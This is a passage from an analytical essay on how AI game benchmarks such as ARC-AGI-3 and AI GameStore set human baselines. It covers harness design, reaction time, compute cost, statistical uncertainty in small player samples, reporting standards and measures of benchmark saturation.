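2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The model searches for a good sequence of moves inside the program, without touching the real game.
4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games in Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding tool that let it keep notes and run programs. The four model configurations that Zeng and colleagues tested scored 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness, 45.4% to 62.3% in coding tools, and 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema.

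To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

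The biggest loss came from removing the rule that stops a plan when something unexpected happens. On one level of ls20, the model assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. Without the rule, it carried on for 42 moves after the game first contradicted its program, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Most people would notice something like this immediately, so this part of Schema arguably makes up for a weakness instead of adding a superhuman ability.

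The planning tools, by contrast, let the model try out huge numbers of moves in its own copy of the game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts none of them as actions. Canaan and colleagues compare this kind of search to giving a chess player extra boards for trying out lines of play, which competitive chess forbids. On another level of ls20, the model needed 65 actions with planning tools and 233 when it had to work out the route itself. A programmer with a laptop and enough time could presumably also have saved many moves. Nobody has measured people under those conditions, so Schema's lead over the human baseline shows what a model can do with tools the people didn't have.

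Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. Their results support this for the models they tested in 2026, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores, like VISTA's, come only from public games.

### Why ARC Prize resisted special harnesses

At launch, the Foundation refused to use any of this for official scores. It wanted the leaderboard to show how well models handle problems that nobody had prepared them for, and argued that a harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. It demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying recorded human moves. It also built a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3%. Scores like these are useless for measuring the model itself.

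The Foundation also had experimental evidence from a harness built by a team at Duke University, which lets a model search its own history of moves with Python code. The team developed the harness on three public games, and the Foundation then tried it on the others, which the team hadn't seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it.

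The Foundation drew two conclusions from this. One was that perception and the API's format weren't holding models back, since a model with the right strategy could solve a game through the same interface. For tr87, that seems correct about the API. But the harness also let the model analyse frames with code, so the model's success doesn't show that it could understand a raw text grid just by reading it.

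The other conclusion was that specially built harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. The result on bp35 supports this, but the Duke team's entry on the community leaderboard suggests that its harness does transfer to some of them. The entry's score is 50.2% across the 25 public games. Even if the agent had scored 100% on all three development games, it would have needed an average of 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, and the version may differ from the one that the Foundation tested.

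Tools alone don't guarantee a high score either. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted the agent harness OpenClaw to ARC-AGI-3 and gave it memory and code tools. OpenClaw scored only 5.2% on the public games, though the choice of model may partly explain the low score.

#### Where to draw the line

It is hard to say when a harness is too specialised. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, Symbolica published a harness in which a main agent delegates work to other agents, which report back in short summaries. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter lairv noted that the harness didn't qualify for the official leaderboard but that its makers denied it was specific to ARC. François Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

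Trying a harness on other tasks is a better way to check whether it merely encodes the tricks of ARC-AGI-3 than reading its prompts. VISTA uses the same short prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game, and with small changes it also outperformed minimal harnesses on three other sets of games and visual puzzles. On DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of the 21 public games with the Schema harness and 11 with a basic one. Neither result would be expected from a harness that had only encoded tricks for ARC-AGI-3.

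OpenAI's settings are an even clearer case because they contain no strategy for games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and it argues that tests should match the way people use its models. According to The Decoder, Chollet largely accepted this argument. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but he accepted general API settings available to all users. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used different settings, but thought this was tolerable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

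ARC Prize now reports Standard and Provider Adapter scores separately. It uses Standard scores to compare models through the same minimal interface, and Provider Adapter scores to measure how well each model does with the features its developer designed for it. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to beat ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

Reporting both scores is right, but neither is a clean comparison with people. The Standard harness treats all models alike, which is useful for ranking them. But ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems exactly the same test, and the Standard harness doesn't fully meet that aim because people kept their own thoughts between moves. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions on memory. The Foundation's original objection also applies less to it than to Schema or VISTA, because it adds no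 tools for analysing the game.

The line between model and harness will probably keep moving. The Foundation predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually move behind the API. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Once such a feature is built in, it counts as part of the model on the official leaderboard.

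### Reaction time and pauses

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't penalize a model for responding slowly, but many AI GameStore games keep moving while the player decides, so Ying and colleagues pause them every second for the models. During each pause, the model gets recent screenshots, its own notes and its last few actions, and chooses what to press in each of the next five 0.2-second steps. The game then runs for a second and pauses again, 120 times in all.

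A person sees 60 frames per second and can change course at any moment, while a model has to commit to a full second of play before it sees the result of its first key press. If an obstacle appears just after the game resumes, the model can't react to it until the next pause. But the model can think for as long as it likes while the game is paused.

If slow reactions caused most of the gap, it should be much smaller on games that hardly depend on timing. Ying and colleagues checked this with the games they had rated 2 or lower out of 5 for timing and coordination, and the gap was about the same. The models scored between 5.9% and 8.2% of the human median on those games, compared with 4.7% to 8.3% on all 100.

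The pauses make this result more convincing. In AI GameStore, a person's two minutes run down while they think about a puzzle, but the game pauses while a model computes its next move. Slow games should therefore suit models particularly well, yet people still scored more than ten times as much. The games on which models did worst mainly tested planning and social reasoning rather than quick reactions.

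The check is imperfect because a rating of 2 still allows for some timing, such as steering a character down a wide corridor, so the group includes some real-time games. Scoring the 55 puzzles and turn-based games separately would be a cleaner test. Reaction time probably does hurt models on some of the fastest games, but it can't explain most of the overall gap.

The rest of the harness may matter more. Ying and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on the ten public games, and it scored 12.46% of the human median, about twice the 5.91% that Opus 4.5 scored in their usual harness. This is weak evidence because the model changed along with the harness, and because the 95% confidence interval for the lower score, about 2% to 17%, includes the higher score.

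The VISTA results are more informative because they keep the model fixed. On the same ten games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the human median with VISTA and far lower with a minimal harness. This shows that by October 2026, the choice of harness could determine whether a model scored above or below the human baseline on these games. Sol is much newer than the models in the original study, so the results don't show that a better harness would have closed the gap for them.

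### The cost of thinking

Neither benchmark counts the computation a model uses between moves, so a model can improve its score by thinking longer. Astra did so in the Standard harness when its effort was raised from low to maximum.

Canaan and colleagues discuss several ways to compare computation, including energy, memory and money, and find problems with all of them. ARC Prize's figures illustrate the difficulty. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human players cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. They finished 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each finished game cost about $35 including the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

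Most of the money spent on human players paid for their time rather than the energy their brains used. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a brain's work costs 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session. By that measure, Astra cost hundreds of thousands of times more per game than a person, although this overstates the gap because the price of an API covers much more than electricity.

Setting an equal budget would therefore require deciding what to equalise. If the limit were $35, the cost of a finished human game, Astra would have had to play at about a tenth of the cost of its best run. Even its cheapest run with the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%, cost $315 per game.

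## How many players does a baseline need, and what must be reported?

A human baseline depends on who was tested, even with the same harness and formula. If ARC Prize had tested a different group of ten people, some games would have had more solvers and others fewer, so the baselines would have been different. The likely error in a baseline depends on how many people played each game and, for some claims, also on how many games there were.

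### People, games and luck

Error in a measured gap between humans and models comes from the choice of people, the choice of games, and variation between attempts by the same player or model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures the parts that concern models. "Prediction noise" is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and "data noise" comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another equally good one. Repeat runs average out prediction noise but not data noise. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model's answers are the same on every run. Another hundred questions could easily reverse the order, because A's score would typically vary by about five questions from set to set.

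Games are probably noisy in both ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* warns that repeated runs can give very different results, particularly on complex tasks with many steps.

A person can play a game for the first time only once, whereas researchers can run a model on it repeatedly. A person's first attempt therefore mixes skill with luck. This matters little when a baseline includes many people, because the differences between their attempts already reflect both. It's a bigger problem for *VISTA*'s human reference on GameWorld, which comes from one novice, so there is no way to estimate how differently another novice would have done.

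Whether the choice of games counts as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has larger uncertainty intervals. The claim that people beat models on these 25 games doesn't need the larger interval, but the claim that people learn unfamiliar games better than models does, because it covers games outside the benchmark.

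### Why more players can't replace more games

Suppose every player in a study plays every game. Players differ in skill with variance σ_P², games differ in difficulty with variance σ_G², and σ_E² covers everything else. With R players and C games, the variance of the average score is

σ_P²/R + σ_G²/C + σ_E²/(R × C)

This is a special case of a formula that Owen (2007) derives in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* for tables with missing entries. The middle term doesn't depend on the number of players, so adding players doesn't change the error from the choice of games.

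ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games show roughly how large this limit is. The average completion rate is 45%, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between games. Testing only ten or so people per game would produce about half of that variance by chance, and the rest comes from real differences between the games.

| Design | Standard error of the average completion rate |
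|---|---|
| 25 games, tested as they were | 3.9 points |
| 25 games, unlimited players | 2.8 points |
| 50 games, as many players per game as now | 2.8 points |
| 100 games, as many players per game as now | 2.0 points |

The 95% interval for the completion rate is 40% to 50% for these 25 games alone and 37% to 53% for games like them. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow if the same people played several games, and neither applies to the hidden games. Testing everyone in the world on the 25 games would narrow the wider interval about as much as building 25 more games.

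Using too few people in a baseline can impose a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which language models act as judges. With a single judge, the reliability of MT-Bench, a chatbot test, cannot exceed 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many questions it includes. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions takes 25 judges.

### Two solvers out of ten

If two out of ten people solve a game, the best estimate of its solve rate is 20%, but the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it. For a share *p* of *n* players, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

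[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If two out of ten players solve the game, this gives a range of about 6% to 51%, so the share of the public that could solve it may be very small or about half.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable with so few players. The table compares both formulas on real and invented results.

| Game | Solved | Wilson interval | Textbook interval |
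|---|---|---|---|
| Invented game | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | −5% to 45% |
| bp35 | 2 of 14 | 4% to 40% | −4% to 33% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| lp85 | 15 of 54 | 18% to 41% | 16% to 40% |

A negative solve rate is impossible, and ten successes don't prove that everyone can solve r11l. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated results with known true values. Even with 100 data points, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Simple resampling also did badly on small samples, while Wilson and basic Bayesian intervals did well. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) had already recommended the Wilson interval and a Bayesian alternative for small samples.

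Even the Wilson interval is a little too high for games that barely qualified for ARC-AGI-3, because it doesn't account for the two-solver rule. True solve rates below 6% are more plausible than the interval implies.

### Four completers and a median

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of people who completed it, so it often depends on even fewer people. Suppose four people complete a level in 20, 30, 45 and 90 actions. The baseline is 45. If the slowest person had given up, it would be 30, and a model that takes 60 actions would score (30/60)² = 25% instead of (45/60)² = 56%.

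Resampling gives a rough idea of what other results were possible. The table shows the results of drawing four people at random from these four, with repeats allowed, and taking the upper median of each draw.

| Baseline | How often it comes up | Score of a model that takes 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 11% |
| 30 | 26% | 25% |
| 45 | 43% | 56% |
| 90 | 26% | 115% |

The same run could earn a quarter of the credit or the maximum, depending on who happened to play.

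Four people are too few to trust even this exercise. Each completer has an even chance of being faster or slower than the true median, so the chance that all *n* fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^*n*. With four completers, the range from fastest to slowest misses the true median one time in eight. Six completers are needed to bring that chance below 5%. Thirteen of the 25 public games had fewer than six completers, so a 95% interval for the baseline on their last levels, which carry the most weight, requires further assumptions about how action counts vary.

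The upper median is also slightly lenient when few people finish. If two people complete the level, the baseline is the slower person's count, and on average two thirds of everyone able to complete the level would beat it. If ten people complete it, about 55% would beat the baseline.

These errors matter a lot for claims about a single game but less for a model's total score, because the 55 semi-private games together have at least 330 levels, so lucky and unlucky baselines partly cancel out.

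### An interval for the whole gap

Resampling individual plays makes the interval for the gap too narrow, because plays by the same person tend to resemble each other, as do plays of the same game. Owen shows that this method understates the variance from players by a factor of roughly the number of plays per person, and the variance from games by a factor of roughly the number of plays per game. In AI GameStore, both numbers are about ten, so if differences between players and between games dominate, the interval will be about a third as wide as it should be.

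Owen's alternative treats the data as a table with a row for each player and a column for each game, and resamples both. For a human-model gap, it could work like this:

1. Draw players at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the study.
2. Draw games separately in the same way.
3. Keep every play whose player and game both came up. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if the player came up twice and the game three times, the play counts six times.
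4. Calculate the human baseline from these plays and the model's score on the same games, choosing one of the model's runs at random for each game.
5. Record the gap and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method can be exact for data like this. Owen's version usually makes the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

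In ARC-AGI-3, resampling players could also leave a level without a baseline. If only two people completed a level, about 13% of the draws would include neither of them. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes a variant that gives every player and every game a random weight and multiplies the two, which keeps every player in the sample as long as all the weights are above zero.

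Either version requires knowing which plays came from the same person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this information can make evidence look stronger than it is, though it studies people's ratings of text rather than games. In one comparison of two simulated models, the p-value was 0.019 without accounting for the fact that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045 after accounting for it. A smaller p-value means stronger apparent evidence of a difference. On a set of social media comments, accounting for raters who had judged the same batch raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on half the measures.

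Using the same games for people and models, as in step 4, removes some of the noise from the comparison, because an unusually hard game can lower both scores. In Wang's example of two models on 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 if both models face the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 if the researcher also averages over repeat runs. The reduction is probably smaller when comparing people with models, since they often struggle with different things. On a difficult science exam, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

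### Why a large gap is hard to erase

Suppose the interval for a gap extends 8 points in each direction. If the measured gap is 5 points, the interval runs from a 13-point human lead to a 3-point model lead, so we can't tell from the study who is ahead. A measured gap of 90 points would have an interval of 82 to 98, and even twice the error would leave people at least 74 points ahead.

Ying and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the top six models, but all six scored so far below the median person that humans were clearly ahead. Their formula treats each game's human median as exact, although it comes from only about ten people. If those medians were typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of each other, the error would mostly average out over 100 games, and the best model's score of 8.5 could be anywhere from 7.9 to 9.2. On the one game that mainly tests social reasoning,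 the same error would mean the models' average of 3.4 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.5.

Sampling intervals cover only errors that would vary between repetitions of a study. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score in every repetition, so readers could not have learned from any interval how much better Sol could do with images and a continuous memory.

### What precision costs

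The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of players, so halving it takes about four times as many players. The table shows this for games that one person in five solves, at a cost of about $13 per attempt plus $5 per solve, as in ARC Prize's study.

| Players per game | 95% interval for the solve rate | Cost for 135 games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% to 51% | $19,000 |
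| 50 | 11% to 33% | $95,000 |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | $189,000 |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | $756,000 |

Testing ten players per game would cost about as much as GPT-6 Astra's best run on 55 games. Human testing is cheap by that standard, so 50 players per game wouldn't be too much to ask of a benchmark this important.

How to divide a fixed budget between people and tasks is less clear. Studies of human ratings have reached opposite conclusions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings each on half as many documents. The findings may differ because the researchers wanted to measure different things. In Pandita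 and colleagues' experiments, many raters per item were most useful for measures that compare the whole spread of opinions.

The same probably applies to games. Builders who mainly want to rank models should add games, while those who want to know how hard a particular game is for people should add players. For an average over many similar games, the choice depends on prices. The public ARC-AGI-3 completion rates imply that the best number of players per game is roughly

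√(12 × cost of a new game / cost of one play)

The 12 is the variance between players on the same game divided by the variance between games. If a game costs $1,500 to build (an invented figure) and each play costs $15, the best number of players per game is about 35. If adapting an existing game costs only $150, the best number is about 11. Ten players per game is therefore reasonable when games are cheap, but too few when they are expensive.

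When a baseline uses completers, it makes more sense to set a target number of completers than a target number of players. Getting six completers takes about 13 players on a typical public game, but about 36 on sp80, which one in six people finished.

### Representative adults or skilled players

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, proposes testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the models. The sample is broad to capture more of the range of human ability, and includes only adults with this education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge and skills that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

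The framework then reports the percentage of the sample that a model outperforms. "Better than 70% of educated adults" is much easier to understand than "85% of the human baseline", but measuring it takes many people. With ten players, each one accounts for ten percentage points. The framework also covers models that reach the 99th percentile, but a study needs 299 people for a 95% chance of including at least one person from the top 1%.

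Neither of the main game studies comes close to this standard. ARC Prize calls the people who tried each game a "small uncontrolled panel", and they all had to be able to visit a San Francisco testing centre on a weekday. AI GameStore's players came from Prolific and were 39 years old on average, according to *VISTA*. Recruiting more people from the same places would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the samples more representative.

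Skilled players are also worth testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes experts as the most informative comparison in many cases, because people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for a highly capable model. In games, skilled players are also efficient to test, because most finish and so provide an action count for every level. But their scores don't show how a model compares with the public, so ordinary adults are the better main baseline for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3. A few skilled players would be a useful addition if the builders report those players' scores separately.

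### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers a different field, but its requirements for human baselines apply to games almost unchanged. At a minimum, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications and results, and the time and resources they were allowed. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited and motivated participants, how long participants actually spent, how uncertain the results are, why the evaluators chose the statistic they reported, and how the human test differed from the AI test. The standard also recommends setting the sample size in advance by calculating how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Its hypothetical example of good reporting gives an average score of 62% for 15 experts, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%.

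*ARC-AGI-3* would meet many of these requirements, since it describes the participants' pay, time limits and playing times in detail. Its biggest omission is that it gives each human baseline as a single action count, with no uncertainty interval. Most benchmarks report far less. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked the public documentation of 635 AI benchmarks against a list of recommended items, and the median benchmark covered 10.7% of them.

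To judge a human-model gap on a game benchmark, a reader needs to know:

- who played, and how the builders recruited and paid them
- how many people tried each game, and how many completed each level
- how many attempts each person had, and how much practice beforehand
- the time limit, and how long people actually played
- the exact instructions
- the interface people used, and how it differed from the model's
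- which plays or people the builders excluded, and by what rule
- which statistic they used as the baseline, and whether it includes people who got stuck
- the spread of human results, with intervals for the baseline and the gap
- where to find the raw play records, with an anonymous code that identifies each player across games

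## Does the size of the gap measure the room left on a benchmark?

If people and models play under the same conditions, a benchmark has at least as much room left as the gap between their scores. It may have more, so plenty of room can remain after models close the gap. The gap also doesn't show whether models will spread out over the remaining range, so a benchmark with a large gap can still barely separate them.

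### When every model is close to zero

At launch, ARC-AGI-3 had almost as much headroom as a benchmark can have. *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT 5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. If each of the 55 semi-private games has six levels, matching the human baseline on the first level of one game adds about 0.09 percentage points to a model's score. Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini was therefore equivalent to about one such level, and its lead over Grok to about five.

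Luck could account for differences that small. If the models earned all their points by matching people on a few first levels, Opus's lead over Gemini is less than half a standard error, and its lead over Grok is about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The differences would be more reliable if the models had instead finished many levels slowly. The order also changed between March and April, when Opus 4.6 overtook both Gemini and GPT 5.4.

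A floor effect can also hide large differences in ability. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on a game in which the player must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in the easy games and seven or eight in the hard ones. Ten of the models failed all 100 hard games, but their success rates on the easy games ranged from 16.5% to 80%.

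Ziomek and colleagues then trained one of the ten models, Qwen 2.5-7B, to pick better links. Its success rate tripled on the easy games, from 22.5% to 67.5%, and rose from 1.3% to 4.6% on the medium ones. It stayed at zero on the hard games, so those games alone would have shown no benefit from the training. The training games had shortest routes of two to six clicks, so the model may have learned nothing that helps on longer routes. But it may also have been improving on them without yet winning a game, and its score would be zero in either case.

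AI GameStore's top models were hard to rank mainly because of noise. Ying and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 ranked first with 8.26% of the human median (95% interval 5.9% to 11.3%) and Llama 4 Maverick ranked sixth with 5.91% (4.3% to 7.8%), so the two intervals overlap. If those two scores are right and new games vary as much as the existing ones, the benchmark would need about 170 games to separate first place from sixth, and about 5,000 to separate first from second. Comparing the models game by game might take fewer. The team needs about half an hour to build a game, so it could easily build 170, but building 5,000 would take 2,500 hours. That work would establish a 7% relative difference between two models that both score far below the human median.

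When ARC-AGI-3 launched, adding easier levels would have revealed more about models than adding equally hard games, because models scored zero on almost every level.

### Measuring saturation by separation

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation into an index from 0 to 1, which they calculate from the five best models' scores and the number of test questions, *n*.

1. Estimate the noise in the best and the fifth-best score. For a score *s*, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*).
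2. Combine the two standard errors by adding their squares and taking the square root.
3. Divide the difference between the two scores by the combined standard error. Call the result *R*.
4. The index is e^(−*R*²).

If the five models are tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The further apart the models are relative to the noise, the closer the index gets to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

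On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The combined standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22.

The first step of the formula uses √*n* where an ordinary standard error would use *n*, so a test of 500 questions is treated as though it had only about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with the ordinary formula the largest would almost never count as saturated. With the ordinary standard error, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 ("very high") to 0.14 ("low"), although the difference between its first- and fifth-ranked models still isn't statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues made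 the same change for all their benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

The index also can't distinguish top scores near the ceiling from top scores near the floor. The definition requires the top models to be close to the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the best model always meets that requirement. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and describe LiveBench as stagnated rather than solved. They add that a stagnated benchmark can start separating models again after a major advance, such as reasoning models. ARC-AGI-3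 began separating models again within months, when GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### Which benchmarks saturate

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks. Most appear in at least five of the evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and the team added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. They include exams such as MMLU, programming tests such as SWE-bench, and ARC-AGI, but no video games, so applying the study's findings to game benchmarks is an extrapolation.

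Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Two properties went with it most consistently:

- **Age.** Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This simple comparison isn't statistically significant, but age remained one of the strongest predictors in a model that included the other properties.
- **Size.** Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Part of this is built into the index, because a larger *n* reduces the estimated noise. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.42 instead of 0.92.

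Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Multiple-choice benchmarks and those where models wrote their own answers showed no clear difference in saturation.

Keeping the test questions private, as ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore do with most of their games, made no clear difference either. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, which AI GameStore plans to do. That seems sensible, although LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which are both updated this way, had indices of 0.99 and 0.77.

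The link with benchmark size is a more immediate problem for game benchmarks because games are expensive to build, and even the larger collections have only about 100. Testing several levels per game helps, but a player who misunderstands a game tends to fail all its later levels, so six levels of one game provide less information than six separate games.

### Three rules for the same benchmark

Other researchers have adopted the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to seven more benchmarks, all of which test writing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a competing rule, counting a benchmark as saturated if the best model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. A rule based on human level would instead count a benchmark as saturated once the best model reaches the human baseline.

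ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of these rules because its scores changed so much. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for nine models from October and November 2026. Four scored between 97.46% and 100%, and the other five between 0.17% and 5.81%. The table uses the top four models for the index at both dates because there were only four at launch.

| Rule | March 2026 | October and November 2026 |
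|---|---|---|
| Best model has reached the human baseline | Not saturated (0.5%) | Saturated (100%) |
| Index of separation among the top models | Very high saturation (0.98) | High saturation (0.82) |
| Best model leads the median by less than 5 points | Saturated (0.2 points) | Not saturated (94 points) |

The index values are probably too high, because the formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, and partial credit is less noisy. Still, the rules give different results at both dates. In March, the rule based on human level correctly shows that scores could rise, but not that the benchmark was nearly useless for ranking the models of the time. The index doesn't show how far scores could rise, since it is high at both dates although the models were at opposite ends of the scale. The comparison with the median model depends heavily on which models are on the list.

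Separation between models is a better criterion than human level for judging whether a benchmark can rank the leading models. Human level is more relevant to whether people can still do something that models can't. Builders who call a benchmark unsaturated usually want to claim that it will measure progress, so they should report how well it separates models, the best score and the maximum, even if they also give a human baseline.

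The list from October and November also shows that a benchmark can be saturated for some models and too hard for others. The five low-scoring models range from 57.5% to 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models score above 90%, so this older benchmark separates the weaker models better than the newer one does.

The lack of scores between 6% and 97% may partly reflect different harnesses, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. ARC Prize also sees "a more binary-like pattern" in how leading models play. Once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If models gain that understanding all at once, their scores will jump from near zero to near the top, and few will fall in the middle.

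### Matching people with room to spare

A benchmark can still have room left after models have caught up with people. For LLM-WikiRace, Ziomek and colleagues took their human baseline from public statistics on The WikiGame Daily, which posts a new challenge of the same kind every day, rather than recruiting players. They gave Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same pairs of pages, and all three succeeded every time, compared with 98.5% for people. People also took at least one more unnecessary step per game, on average, than any of the models.

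On the daily games, then, there is no gap in success rates and no headroom left. But the same three models won only 23%, 15% and 18% of the benchmark's hard games, and the best model in the study, Gemini 3.1, won 29%. If the benchmark had included only the daily games, models would have appeared to have no room to improve at navigating Wikipedia.

Ziomek and colleagues call the human figure a coarse reference, and people and models played under different conditions. People saw every link on a page, while models saw at most 50. When a page had more, the software kept the links closest to the target. This affected less than a third of pages. Most of the retested models did about as well when the software kept only the best link and filled the rest of the list with random ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on the medium games. The shorter list may therefore have given some models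 an advantage over people.

No one has measured how people do on the hard games, so the human-model gap there is unknown and could even favour the models. But there is evidence of headroom even without human results, because a player with a complete map could win every game. Every hard game has a route of at most eight clicks, the player gets 30 clicks, and the list of 50 links always includes one that leads along a shortest route.

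A player who sees only the titles of links might not be able to score 100%, because some targets are so obscure that finding them in 30 steps may take luck. The highest realistic score is therefore somewhere between 29% and 100%. Models could probably improve at least somewhat, though, because they often failed in ways that look avoidable. In one game, Gemini 3 had to find Rojhuwas, a village in India. It reached the right district within about seven steps, then spent most of the rest of the game going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari.

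Atari is a clearer example, because the program Rainbow typically beat the professional tester but stayed far below the human world records on largely the same games. People also score below the maximum on clembench and TurtleSoup-Bench, so a model could match their scores and still have room to improve.

### Measuring distance from perfect play

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, used no human baseline. Their test, PlyBench, has models play tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim (a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles). Tic-tac-toe and Nim are small enough for a program to search every possible continuation, so the researchers could check whether each of a model's moves in those games was optimal. They left out positions where every legal move was equally good, since the choice of move there doesn't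 distinguish strong players from weak ones.

In tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 88% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 99.5% of the time. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. These models have no room left to improve at Nim, and a human baseline couldn't change that conclusion.

Perfect play also shows the maximum score, which isn't always obvious. In tic-tac-toe, the best result against a perfect opponent is a draw, so a model that never wins may be playing perfectly. In Connect Four, the player who moves first can force a win, so if the players alternate who goes first, the highest possible win rate against a perfect opponent is 50%.

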